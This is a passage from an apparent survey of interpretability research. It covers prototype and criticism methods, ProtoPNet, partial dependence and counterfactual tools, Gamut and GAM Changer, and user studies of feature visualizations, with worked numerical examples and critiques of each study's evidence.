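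The program then moves the clusters toward her choice. If she marks "green" as important in cluster A, it assigns every green value to A and all other values at random, and resumes Gibbs sampling from there. Starting near her choice makes the sampler more likely to settle on a grouping she likes, even if others fit the data equally well. If the result contradicts a change she was only somewhat confident about, the program displays a message naming the variable and invites her to repeat the change with high confidence.

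Kim and colleagues tested iBCM with 24 participants, using sets of coloured, patterned shapes that could be grouped in several equally good ways. Participants first said how they wanted to group the shapes. They then rated how well the original model's grouping matched their preference, changed the grouping with iBCM and rated it again. The second ratings were significantly higher for all eight sets of shapes.

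The experiment shows that people could get the grouping they had in mind by using the controls, but not that they learned anything about how the model works. Improvement was also likely because the original model had no information about what participants wanted, and they gave the second rating only after they had finished adjusting the result. A comparison group that clicked through random groupings would have shown how much the controls added. The size of the improvement is also unclear. Kim and colleagues report test statistics of about 6.1 for each set, but the statistic for the paired test they name cannot exceed 4.9 (the square root of 24) with 24 people, so they must have calculated something else.

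Kim's (2015) doctoral thesis, *Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Human Machine Collaboration*, later included a comparison like this. She asked twelve teachers of introductory programming to list the different approaches that students had taken to homework problems. The teachers used iBCM for some problems and, for others, a version whose only control was a button for a new grouping. They had ten minutes per problem. They liked iBCM more and agreed that it helped them explore the full range of submissions, but they reported no significant difference in how many types of submission the two tools had shown them. One teacher had fewer insights with the simpler tool but "was more sure of them", and another said the simpler tool forced her to read the code instead of skimming it.

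All of these results are ratings. The teachers also wrote down the approaches they found, and counting how many they found with each tool would have given better evidence, especially since people in an earlier experiment did better with prototypes but showed no preference for them.

### Adding criticisms

Prototypes can mislead people even when each is accurate. If every prototype of a dog is a Labrador on grass, a viewer may conclude that the dataset has no other kind of dog image. In her thesis, Kim suggested learning several different prototypes per cluster. In 2016 she, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo introduced MMD-critic, which selects prototypes and then adds criticisms, instances that the prototypes represent badly.

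The name comes from maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of points differ. It requires a kernel, a function k that gives the similarity of two points, usually close to 1 for near-identical points and close to 0 for very different ones. For a dataset X and a set of prototypes P,

MMD² = average k within X − 2 × average k between X and P + average k within P

MMD-critic searches for the prototypes that minimize this expression. The middle term rewards prototypes that resemble many data points, and the last term penalizes prototypes that resemble each other.

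Suppose a dataset of twenty dog photographs has nine of a dog standing, nine of a dog lying down and two of a dog in a costume. For simplicity, let the similarity be 1 within each group and 0 between groups. The average similarity within the dataset is then 0.45² + 0.45² + 0.1² = 0.415. The possible pairs of prototypes score as follows.

| Prototypes | Average between data and prototypes | Average within prototypes | MMD² |
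| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two standing | 0.45 | 1 | 0.515 |
| One standing, one in costume | 0.275 | 0.5 | 0.365 |
| One standing, one lying | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.015 |

The method picks one standing and one lying dog, which represent the dataset well but give no hint that some dogs wear costumes. To find criticisms, it calculates for every photograph x

witness(x) = average k between x and the data − average k between x and the prototypes

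A standing or lying dog scores 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05, and a dog in a costume scores 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. The method chooses the photographs with the largest absolute values, so it picks a costumed dog. A further term favors variety among the criticisms, which might otherwise all show the same kind of exception. Trying every possible set would take too long, so at each step the program adds the instance that improves the score most. For suitable kernels, this procedure is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score for the prototypes.

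Because of the absolute value, a criticism can also come from a group with too many prototypes. If both prototypes were standing dogs, every standing dog would have a witness value of 0.45 − 1 = −0.55 and could appear as a criticism despite being ordinary. A viewer would then be wrong to assume that every criticism is a rare exception.

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo called a method interpretable if a person can predict its results correctly and efficiently, which is close to what forward simulation tests. In their pilot study, a small number of people assigned new images to groups after seeing different selections of the data, and they did best after seeing prototypes and criticisms together. The study was too small to measure the benefit. Like the recipe experiment, it concerned what a group of data contains. MMD-critic needs only data and a kernel, so on its own it explains a dataset. To explain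 a classifier, one would have to apply it to the classifier's output, for example all the photographs it labelled "dog", or use a kernel that compares the classifier's internal activations.

### Prototypes inside a neural network

The prototypes in the Bayesian Case Model are part of the model itself, but the model works on variables with a few discrete values, so it is of little use for photographs. Rudin's group at Duke University therefore built prototypes into neural networks. In the first version, by Oscar Li and colleagues, each prototype stood for a whole image, and a second network had to turn it back into pixels to make it viewable. For natural photographs, the resulting pictures were not realistic. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) solved this in *This Looks Like That* with ProtoPNet, whose prototypes are patches of real training images. They describe their work as related "very closely"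 to the Bayesian Case Model.

ProtoPNet begins with an ordinary convolutional network, which for a bird photograph produces a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a list of at least 128 numbers that describe roughly what is in that part of the picture. A prototype is a list of the same length. The network has ten prototypes for each of 200 species, and it compares each of them with all 49 cells by the formula

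similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where d is the distance between the cell and the prototype, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001, the scores are as follows.

| Squared distance d² | Similarity |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.02 | 3.93 |
| 0.3 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

The score rises steeply as the distance approaches zero, so one very close match counts for more than several loose ones. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype. For a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, Chen and colleagues report a score of 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a similar bird.

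The last layer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each species. In another example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 against one of its wing. With weights of 1, these two matches would add 10.9 points to the species' total. The explanation is essentially a list of these scores, weights and totals, with each prototype shown next to the part of the new photograph that matched it.

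In the first of three training stages, the program adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together, with the last layer's weights fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and at −0.5 between a prototype and any other species. The program penalizes wrong answers. It also favors adjustments that bring some cell of each image close to a prototype of its own species and keep all its cells far from prototypes of other species. Without this preference, a prototype might come to represent a feature that many birds share, such as an ordinary black eye.

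At the end of this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not match any real patch. The second stage replaces it with the nearest cell from a training image of the same species, so the patch that a viewer sees then corresponds exactly to the numbers the network uses. The replacement could change predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove that it won't if the prototypes move only a little and the top species is far enough ahead. This guarantee is rather narrow, because with ten prototypes per species it requires a lead of about 14 points, more than the woodpecker's head and wing earned together. The third stage adjusts the last layer's weights and pushes the negative ones toward zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "it is this species because it doesn't look like that one".

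Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary versions of six convolutional networks on cropped bird photographs. ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary version for two of the networks and less accurate for four, by at most 3.5 percentage points. The team reached 84.8% accuracy, close to the best networks of the time, by adding the scores of three ProtoPNets. The combined model still scores each species by its prototypes, but it uses thirty per species instead of ten, which is more than most people would want to check.

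### What the patches leave open

Chen and colleagues argue that most explanations of image classifiers are made after the fact and may not reflect how the network reached its answer, whereas ProtoPNet's prototypes are part of the calculation. The 2025 review *This looks like what?* gives three reasons why researchers consider such networks interpretable: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two, but not that the prototypes are meaningful to a person.

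Chen and colleagues found that some prototypes had closest patches from several species. These prototypes usually showed background, such as leaves or sky, and the program can remove them automatically. Even with a good prototype, the viewer has to guess whether the network matched colour, shape or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) alters one visual property of an image at a time, such as its hue or texture, and measures how far the similarity score falls. If the score drops sharply when the hue changes, colour was part of the match.

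The location of a match is also less certain than it looks. To show where a prototype matched, ProtoPNet stretches the 7 × 7 grid of scores to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest-scoring 5% of the area. But in a deep convolutional network, the numbers in one cell depend on much more of the picture than the part directly beneath it, so a box around the head doesn't prove that the network used only the head.

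The score sheet thus shows exactly how ProtoPNet adds up its evidence, but much less clearly what each piece of evidence is. Chen and colleagues used worked examples to support their claim that the network reasons like an ornithologist. Tests of whether people see the same similarities as the network came later. Prototype networks also soon became editable. Yao Ming and colleagues (2019) adapted the approach to sequences such as sentences and let users add, revise or delete prototypes, as Kim's users had done with clusters. A user who deletes a misleading prototype and retrains the network can see which predictions change, and so learn something about that prototype that she could not have learned from its patch alone.

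## Interactive tools for probing a model's predictions, 2015 to 2020

People can delete a prototype to see what changes only in networks that have prototypes. From about 2015, visualization and interface researchers built tools for many kinds of models, which they treated as black boxes, running them on new inputs without looking inside. *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016) suggests that this could remove an apparent conflict between accuracy and interpretability. If people can understand a model from its behaviour, its internal structure can be as complicated as accuracy requires. But a complicated model also has more behaviour to explore, and a person can test only a small part of it.

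### Partial dependence

One basic "what if" question is how a model's predictions change, on average, when one input variable changes. Jerome Friedman, who had worked on PRIM-9, introduced partial dependence in 2001 to answer it. For a variable j and a value v,

PD(v) = (1/N) × Σ f(row i with variable j set to v)

where f is the model and the sum runs over all N rows of the data. The computer sets the variable to v in every row, leaves the other variables alone, runs the model on the altered rows and averages the predictions. Repeating this for many values of v gives a curve.

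The average can hide opposite effects. If a drug raises the predicted risk by 10 points for half of the patients and lowers it by 10 points for the other half, the average curve is flat. The single-case version, which Alex Goldstein and colleagues called individual conditional expectation, draws a separate curve for each row.

A more serious problem is that the altered rows may describe things that don't exist. As Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) point out in *Gamut*, partial dependence assumes that the variables are uncorrelated. Suppose a dataset contains three houses, with 50, 100 and 150 square metres and 2, 4 and 6 rooms. A model prices them at $3,000 per square metre, adds $600,000 to any house with less than 15 square metres per room, and otherwise ignores the number of rooms. All three real houses have 25 square metres per room, so the model adds nothing to their prices. The partial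 dependence on rooms, in thousands of dollars, is as follows.

| House | Set to 2 rooms | Set to 4 rooms | Set to 6 rooms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 m² | 150 | 750 | 750 |
| 100 m² | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 150 m² | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Average | 300 | 500 | 500 |

Going from two rooms to four seems to add 200 thousand to the price of a house. The whole increase comes from the prediction for a tiny house with four rooms, which is close to arbitrary because the training data has no such house. The first three rows are the single-case curves. They contain the same impossible houses, but a viewer can see that the jump comes from only one house.

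### Prospector

*Interacting with Predictions* (Krause, Perer and Ng, 2016) presents Prospector, a system that makes partial dependence interactive. For a chosen patient, Prospector shows each input variable as a horizontal bar coloured by the predicted risk at each value, with a circle at the patient's actual value. When the user drags a circle, the prediction updates immediately, tracing the patient's single-case curve for that variable. The first change stays in place when the user drags a second circle, so the user can find effects that appear only when two variables change together.

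Prospector can also sort the variables by how much changing each one would affect the prediction, and it marks the suggested new values with white circles. If it has information about which values are impossible, it greys them out and snaps the slider back. This is easy to set up for a negative age, but much harder for unlikely combinations, such as a tiny house with four rooms.

Krause, Perer and Bertini describe a fault that Prospector revealed in a model. Predicted risk should have risen with blood glucose, but the curve of risk against glucose had a valley at the average value. A histogram under the curve showed that most patients were at this value. Many test results had been missing from the data, and someone had filled them in with the average. Most patients in the valley therefore had no measurement, and their outcomes had little to do with the recorded number. Without the histogram,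 a viewer might have looked for a medical reason for the valley.

Krause, Perer and Ng evaluated Prospector with a case study of a team of data scientists improving models that predict diabetes onset. A case study can show that a tool is useful to one team, but not how often other people would notice a valley like this one or interpret it correctly.

### Counterfactual search

A person with forty sliders may never find the smallest change that reverses a prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell therefore treated the search as an optimization problem. Given an input x and a desired output y′, the computer looks for the changed input x′ that minimizes

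λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes x′ for missing the desired output, and the second penalizes it for being far from the original. They suggest measuring distance as

d(x, x′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ

where MADⱼ, the median absolute deviation, measures the typical spread of variable j. Adding up absolute differences, instead of their squares, tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few variables.

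λ determines how much the desired output matters. Suppose there is one variable, the output starts at 0 and rises by 1 for each unit of distance, and the desired output is 1. The expression is smallest at a distance of 1 − 1/(2λ), which is 0.5 for λ = 1, 0.95 for λ = 10 and 0.995 for λ = 100. The program therefore raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. For a neural network, it can repeatedly adjust x′ in the direction that lowers the expression fastest. This may end at a local minimum, so the result is not always the smallest possible change.

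DiCE, which Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan published in 2020, looks for several counterfactuals at once. It averages the two penalties, for missing the desired prediction and for distance from the original input, over the whole set and subtracts a reward for diversity. The reward is the determinant of a matrix of similarities between every pair of counterfactuals, where similarity is 1/(1 + distance). For two counterfactuals with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so the reward is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if they are 1 unit apart and 0.94 if they are 3 units apart. Because the reward levels off, it strongly discourages duplicates but does little to push apart counterfactuals that already differ.

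The What-If Tool, which Google released in 2018, offers a simpler search alongside sliders and partial dependence curves. A user can edit a case's values and run the model again, or search the dataset for the most similar case that received a different prediction. The match is a real case, so its combination of values is possible, but in a small dataset it may differ from the original in so many ways that the user learns little from it.

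DECE, by Furui Cheng, Yao Ming and Huamin Qu (2020), lets the user set an acceptable range for each variable and then searches for counterfactuals within those ranges. For example, she can rule out any suggestion that would require her to become younger. DECE also shows counterfactuals for whole subgroups, so a developer can check whether a pattern holds beyond one case. Its evaluation consisted of three interviews with experts, according to *GAM Coach* by Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2023).

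GAM Coach performs an exact search, but only for additive models, which predict by adding up a contribution from each variable. It divides each variable's range into bins and calculates in advance how difficult moving to each bin would be and how much it would add to the score. It then finds the set of moves with the lowest total difficulty that raises the score by the required amount, with at most one move per variable. Suppose a score is 0.6 too low. One change would add 0.7 with a difficulty of 3, and two others would add 0.4 and 0.3 with a difficulty of 1 each. GAM Coach picks the last two, which together add 0.7 with a difficulty of 2. Users can specify how hard each variable is for them to change, so the difficulty of a move can vary from person to person.

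### Gamut

Gamut, by Hohman and colleagues, displays additive models. The full name for such a model is a generalized additive model, or GAM, and for a numerical prediction it has the form

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

where β₀ is the average prediction and each f is a curve that gives one variable's contribution. The lender's rule is a special case in which every curve is a straight line. Hohman and colleagues chose this kind of model because it can be about as accurate as more complicated ones on tabular data, and people only need to read line charts to understand it.

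They first interviewed nine machine learning researchers and practitioners about what people should be able to ask of a model. The resulting list included what-if questions, requests for similar cases and comparisons between cases. Gamut has three linked views to answer them:

- The global view draws the curve for each variable, with a histogram of the data underneath. In a model of house prices, a quality rating of 9 adds about $50,000.
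- The local view shows how the contributions for a single house add up to its predicted price. A second house can appear next to it for comparison.
- A table lists all the houses, and the user can filter them or sort them by similarity to the selected one.

Pointing at an item in one view highlights the corresponding items in the others, much like brushing. Hohman and colleagues use this to compare two houses that the model priced at $190,606 and $188,620, which might seem alike from their prices alone. The first has a quality rating of 8, which adds $22,295, and the second has a rating of 6, which subtracts $14,340. Quality alone would make the first house $36,635 more expensive, but other differences cancel out nearly all of that.

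These curves are the model itself, so unlike partial dependence, they involve no averaging over impossible cases. Hohman and colleagues add that training the curves together prevents the model from counting the same evidence twice, but correlated variables can still mislead the viewer. In the earlier example, 3 thousand per square metre and 75 thousand per room fit the three houses equally well, so training could split the price between the two curves in any proportion. A viewer who looked at only one curve might underestimate how much size matters.

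Twelve data scientists at a large technology company each tried Gamut on two models, such as models that predicted house prices and heart disease. All could answer the roughly ten prepared questions about each model. Beginners in machine learning tended to use the local view, more experienced participants used the global curves more often, and the most experienced moved easily between the two. Most asked what-if questions often. Hohman and colleagues were surprised that participants sorted cases by similarity only a couple of times each.

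Participants could not imagine answering the questions without interaction, although people usually studied such models by leafing through printed charts. No group used printed charts, so the study does not show whether participants would have done worse with them. Hohman and colleagues also noticed that participants were eager to explain what they saw before asking whether it was correct, which is a worrying habit when using a tool for finding faults in models.

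### Explanatory debugging

Gamut doesn't let users correct a curve they find to be wrong. Earlier research had let users correct a model through its explanations. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) describes the rules that a system learns from an individual user as a kind of program. If the system learned to sort a user's email from her own choices, she is probably the best person to debug that program, even if she has never written code.

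Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) built EluciDebug, a prototype that sorts email with a naive Bayes classifier, the same kind of model that MineSet displayed in the 1990s. It shows how much each word affected a prediction and lets the user change those amounts. Suppose "baseball" is 12 times as common in a user's work email as in her personal email because one colleague mentions it constantly, and "weekend" is 3 times as common in her personal email. If she has equal amounts of each kind of email, a message containing both words has odds of 12 to 3 of being work email, or a probability of 80%. If she tells the program to ignore "baseball", the odds become 1 to 3, or 25%.

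She could have labelled the message as personal instead. That would have made "baseball" slightly weaker evidence of work email, but also changed the model's estimates for every other word in the message. Crayons users faced a similar problem when they painted over mistakes without knowing what had caused them. As Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, users of such a system can only infer its logic from how its behaviour changes, so it is hard for them to know which correction would help.

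In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues compared people using EluciDebug, a prototype of this approach, with people using a traditional learning system. The EluciDebug group understood their system 52% better and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. This is stronger evidence than a case study or a satisfaction rating because the study had a comparison group and measured understanding. But EluciDebug gave people both explanations and a new way to make corrections, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Its naive Bayes classifier is also unusually easy to explain, since every word has its own adjustable weight.

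Most later models have no such weights for a user to adjust. For those, Teso and colleagues describe methods that turn a correction into new training data or add a penalty during training. For instance, if an image classifier relies on a watermark, the user can mark those pixels as irrelevant, and the program retrains the classifier with a penalty for using them. They also list EluciDebug's design principles, which include giving a complete picture of the model and not overwhelming the user, and note that these conflict. No general method yet satisfied all the principles.

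### Testing data scientists with planted faults

All of these tools rely on the user to notice when something is wrong. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists do. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built these problems into a task for eleven others. The models in the task used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six participants saw charts of an additive model. The other five saw charts of a model made of many decision trees, produced with SHAP, a software package that computes Shapley values. All eleven could explore the data and the model themselves.

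| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Noticed by (of 11) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing values | Age replaced with the average, 38, for a tenth of high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | The same federal jobs listed under three names | 1 |
| Redundant variables | Education included twice in different forms | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Working hours cut at 30, 60 and 90 | 3 |
| Outdated data | A question about using the 1994 model today | 10 |
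| Too few cases | A request for improvements based on 20 errors | 8 |

Participants noticed the four faults in the data only 11 times out of a possible 44, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as noticing. They did much better on the last two problems, which they could recognize without reading a chart closely. The missing ages resemble the missing glucose values that Krause, Perer and Bertini had used to demonstrate Prospector. Here they produced a spike at age 38, and seven of the eleven participants expressed no suspicion about it. One of the seven could not say why that age had such a strong effect but added that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

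A survey of 197 data scientists then tested how much their judgements depended on what the charts contained. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts with the variable names rearranged so that the least important variables appeared the most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for deployment. Across all groups, 18% gave the model a low rating for readiness, 14% were neutral, and about two thirds favoured deploying it.

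Only 5.6% of participants accurately described the score axis of the charts for single predictions, and 1.9% did so for the charts of the whole model. About half didn't understand these axes at all, and many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions. Participants read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts. Three of the researchers had helped create the software for the additive model, but the team had registered this comparison in advance.

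Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists over-trust such tools. The survey shows that people misread the charts, but it is weaker evidence that the charts caused their trust, because no group judged the model without charts and people may approve a model more readily in a survey than at work. Participants saw fixed images, so the survey did not test interactive tools. More experienced participants were more sceptical, but experience accounted for only about 3% of the variation in confidence in the explanations and 7% of the variation in confidence in the model.

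The charts may have caused some of the confusion. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) describes the whole-model charts in both packages as "makeshift" because they rank variables by the average absolute size of their contributions. A variable that adds 10 to every prediction gets the same bar as one that adds 10 to half of them and subtracts 10 from the rest. A person could read that bar correctly and still not know whether the variable raises or lowers predictions. Kaur and colleagues recommend designing tools that encourage slower, more deliberate reasoning and let users ask follow-up questions.

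### GAM Changer

Users who do notice a fault may have no easy way to fix it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, which lets people edit the curves of an additive model. They can select part of a curve and flatten it, drag it up or down, or replace it with a straight line. They can also make it rise steadily, and the program then finds the rising curve closest to the original. Three of the tool's creators had worked on the Kaur study.

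Wang and colleagues edited a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, trained on data from 14,199 patients. The model predicted a lower risk for people with asthma, probably because doctors had treated them sooner, and a sharp drop in risk after the age of 100. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have denied asthmatic patients the care that had kept earlier ones alive. The team removed the effect of asthma and gave patients over 100 the same risk as slightly younger ones.

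GAM Changer showed that the second edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample, that women were overrepresented among those 28, and that the model now wrongly predicted death for two more of them. The program also records users' reasons for each edit and requires them to review every edit before saving the model. These safeguards make an edit's side effects harder to overlook, but they do less to help users notice faults like the spike at 38.

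Testing a model on new data can show whether a pattern arose by chance, but not whether the asthma edit was right. If doctors in the new data also treated asthmatic patients early, the original model would predict their outcomes better than the edited one. The edit is an improvement only if the hospital plans to use the predictions to decide who gets care. Wang and colleagues therefore treat accuracy on existing data as secondary, and they plan to monitor another edited model, for sepsis, in a large hospital.

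Seven data scientists who already used additive models at work tried GAM Changer. All seven gave it the highest rating for enjoyment, but the study did not test whether they could find planted faults. Participants disagreed about what counted as a fault. A model of loan repayment gave applicants with almost no debt lower scores than those with a little more. Five participants thought this made sense, since people without debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one because "we do not want a model to punish people with no debt." Another said he would need to ask finance experts first. One participant worried that with such a tool, "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want."

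## Images that show what a unit responds to, 2009 to 2026

Each curve in an additive model shows the effect of a named variable, such as age. An image classifier's input variables are pixels, which mean almost nothing individually. Between the pixels and the prediction are thousands of units, and nobody decided in advance what any of them should detect. To find out what a unit detects, researchers usually either search a dataset for the images that activate it most or generate such an image, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes.

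### Searching and synthesizing

Searching is the simpler method. In a convolutional network, a unit is usually a channel, which applies one small filter at every position in the image, and researchers often average the results over all positions to get the unit's activation. The computer finds the top-activating images as it would find the top-activating applicants in the lender's archive, and usually displays about nine. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used such images in 2013 to study the layers of an image classifier.

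When properties often occur together, it is hard to tell from images which one a unit responds to. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues give the example of dogs' eyes, which usually appear with dogs' faces. If all nine images for a unit show a dog's face, the unit might detect whole faces or only eyes. Searching a dataset for images also can't find anything that the dataset doesn't contain.

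An image made from scratch could show eyes without a face. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced this approach in 2009. The computer looks for the image x that maximizes

a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It starts with random noise and repeats three steps:

1. Run the image through the network and calculate a(x) − λR(x).
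2. For every pixel, work out how much a slight increase in brightness would raise that value.
3. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises it.

This procedure, called gradient ascent, uses the same calculus as training but changes the image instead of the network's weights. The resulting image is a feature visualization.

The penalty, or regularizer, has a large effect on the image, as an example with two neighbouring pixels shows. Let p and q be their brightness relative to mid-grey, and suppose a unit's activation is 3p − q. Without a penalty, p would rise and q would fall forever. Subtracting a penalty on overall contrast, p² + q², stops this. With a step size of 0.1, the first step from p = q = 0 gives p = 0.3 and q = −0.1, and the values eventually settle at 1.5 and −0.5, a bright pixel beside a dark one. In a full-size image, thousands of such contrasts look like noise.

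One remedy is to penalize differences between neighbours as well, for instance by 2(p − q)². Another is to shift or rotate the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still work after a small movement reliably raise the activation. If a shift swaps the two pixels half the time, the average activation is (3p − q + 3q − p)/2 = p + q, which does not depend on the contrast between them.

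| Regularizer | p | q | Activation (3p − q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrast penalty only | 1.5 | −0.5 | 5.0 |
| Contrast and smoothness penalties | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Contrast penalty and random shifts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The smoother images are easier to look at, but they activate the unit much less. Someone who saw only the last one would conclude that the unit detects brightness, when it is more sensitive to contrast between the two pixels. If photographs rarely contain that contrast, brightness may still be the better description of what the unit does in practice. So a regularizer builds in an assumption about which inputs matter, and the viewer can't tell from the picture alone what that assumption was.

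Another regularizer deals with units that respond to several different things. If a unit responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, gradient ascent might produce a cat every time. The 2017 method of Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, which most of the later experiments tested, can therefore generate several images at once and penalize them for resembling each other. The images will all still show cats if the penalty is too weak, and some will barely activate the unit if it is too strong.

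### The random-direction objection

Both methods assume that a single unit is the right thing to explain. Christian Szegedy and colleagues questioned this early on, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The top images for a unit are those that maximize one activation in a layer. Szegedy's team instead chose random weights v₁, v₂ and so on, and looked for the images that maximize a weighted sum of all the activations in the layer:

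v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + …

In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images that activated a single unit most strongly shared visible properties, such as a diagonal stroke. The top images for random mixtures of units looked just as coherent. Szegedy's team concluded that single units are no better than random mixtures for inspecting what a layer represents.

The reason may be geometric. If similar images have similar activations, the images that score highest along almost any direction will look alike. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations (a₁, a₂) near (3, 3) for zeros, (0, 4) for twos and (4, 0) for sevens. The direction 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ then gives about 4.2 for zeros, 3.2 for twos and 2.4 for sevens. Its top images are all zeros, so a viewer might say that it detects round shapes, although the weights were arbitrary.

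The objection shows that coherent top images are weak evidence that a network has a dedicated detector for what they share. Units may still detect something, and their top images may still describe them correctly. The comparison also relied on looking at rows of images and didn't measure how often viewers would find each kind of row coherent, so single units could still have a moderate advantage. Neither kind of row shows whether later layers use the unit or the direction. Testing that requires changing the activation and observing the effect on the output.

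Some researchers responded by studying a few units in great detail, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) recounts. Others had their own doubts about single units. Olah and colleagues noticed that many feature visualizations were "strange mixtures of ideas", and *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) connects this observation to Szegedy's argument. *Toy Models of Superposition* treats features as directions, which need not coincide with single units. On that view, neither the 2013 results on random directions nor coherent top images can establish which directions are worth looking at.

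### Can people predict a unit's activation?

An explanation of a unit should at least help people predict when the unit will be active. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with a form of forward simulation in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated a unit strongly and one that activated it very little, and had to say which was which. For reference, they saw nine images that activated the unit very strongly and nine that activated it very little, either all photographs or all synthetic. The units came from GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier used in much of the earlier work on feature visualization.

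Ten people in an experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. They also answered 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The accuracy gap between synthetic images and photographs was larger in a second experiment with 23 people, who scored 72% and 91%. People who saw only one highly activating image per unit scored about 65% if it was synthetic and 73% if it was a photograph.

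Experts did no better than lay people in this experiment. Units that Olah and colleagues had singled out as interpretable were not significantly easier for participants than random ones, so the results did not support the common suspicion that published feature visualizations look good because researchers pick the best ones. Seeing images with low activations helped participants, which Borowski and colleagues connect to the criticisms that MMD-critic adds to its prototypes.

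Photographs arguably had an unfair advantage as references because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation should describe how units behave on natural inputs, which seems right. A more serious concern is that participants could succeed by matching overall appearance. Someone who has seen nine dogs' faces will choose a dog over a patch of sky whether the unit detects faces, eyes or fur. The 92% is therefore weak evidence that people knew what activated the unit. Synthetic images were supposed to help people learn this by separating causes that occur together.

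Zimmermann and colleagues designed their 2021 experiment to test that. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a square. In one copy, they placed the square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit detects dogs' eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible. The team recruited participants online and assigned each to one of five conditions, which differed in the reference images shown: synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of both, photographs blurred except for the most important patch, or no images.

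People without references were right 60% of the time. Those with synthetic images scored 67% or 68% (the study gives both figures), and those with any other kind of reference scored 66% or 67%. Each person answered 18 questions, so people with references got about one more right. Someone who always chose the copy that left the main object most visible would have scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores.

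The squares were all the same size, so one that covered the eyes might also cover much of the face, and synthetic images might have done better in a finer test. The result still undermines the main argument for them, because they were no better than photographs at showing which part of an image mattered, and neither was much better than common sense.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, tests whether larger and more accurate models have units that are easier to interpret. They might, because a bigger network has more units, so each could specialize in one thing, and training on more data might make its features more like those that people use. The paper compares nine classifiers, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to a network with 89 million. Two of them were trained on 400 million images instead of about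 a million. More than 1,900 online participants took a test like the one from 2020, on 767 units in total.

Scores with photographs were around 80% for every model, and the newest architectures did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every model on which the researchers tried both. The synthetic images helped most with GoogLeNet and with a network trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input. The result for the second network makes sense, since gradient ascent has fewer misleading patterns to find there. GoogLeNet may have benefited because researchers had spent years tuning the method, choosing most of its settings by how well they worked on that network.

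Zimmermann and colleagues then made the test harder for two of the models. They kept the same reference images but used test photographs that activated the unit less strongly, for example at the 99th percentile of its activation instead of the very top. That is still a high activation, since only 10,000 images in a dataset of a million exceed it. But accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images.

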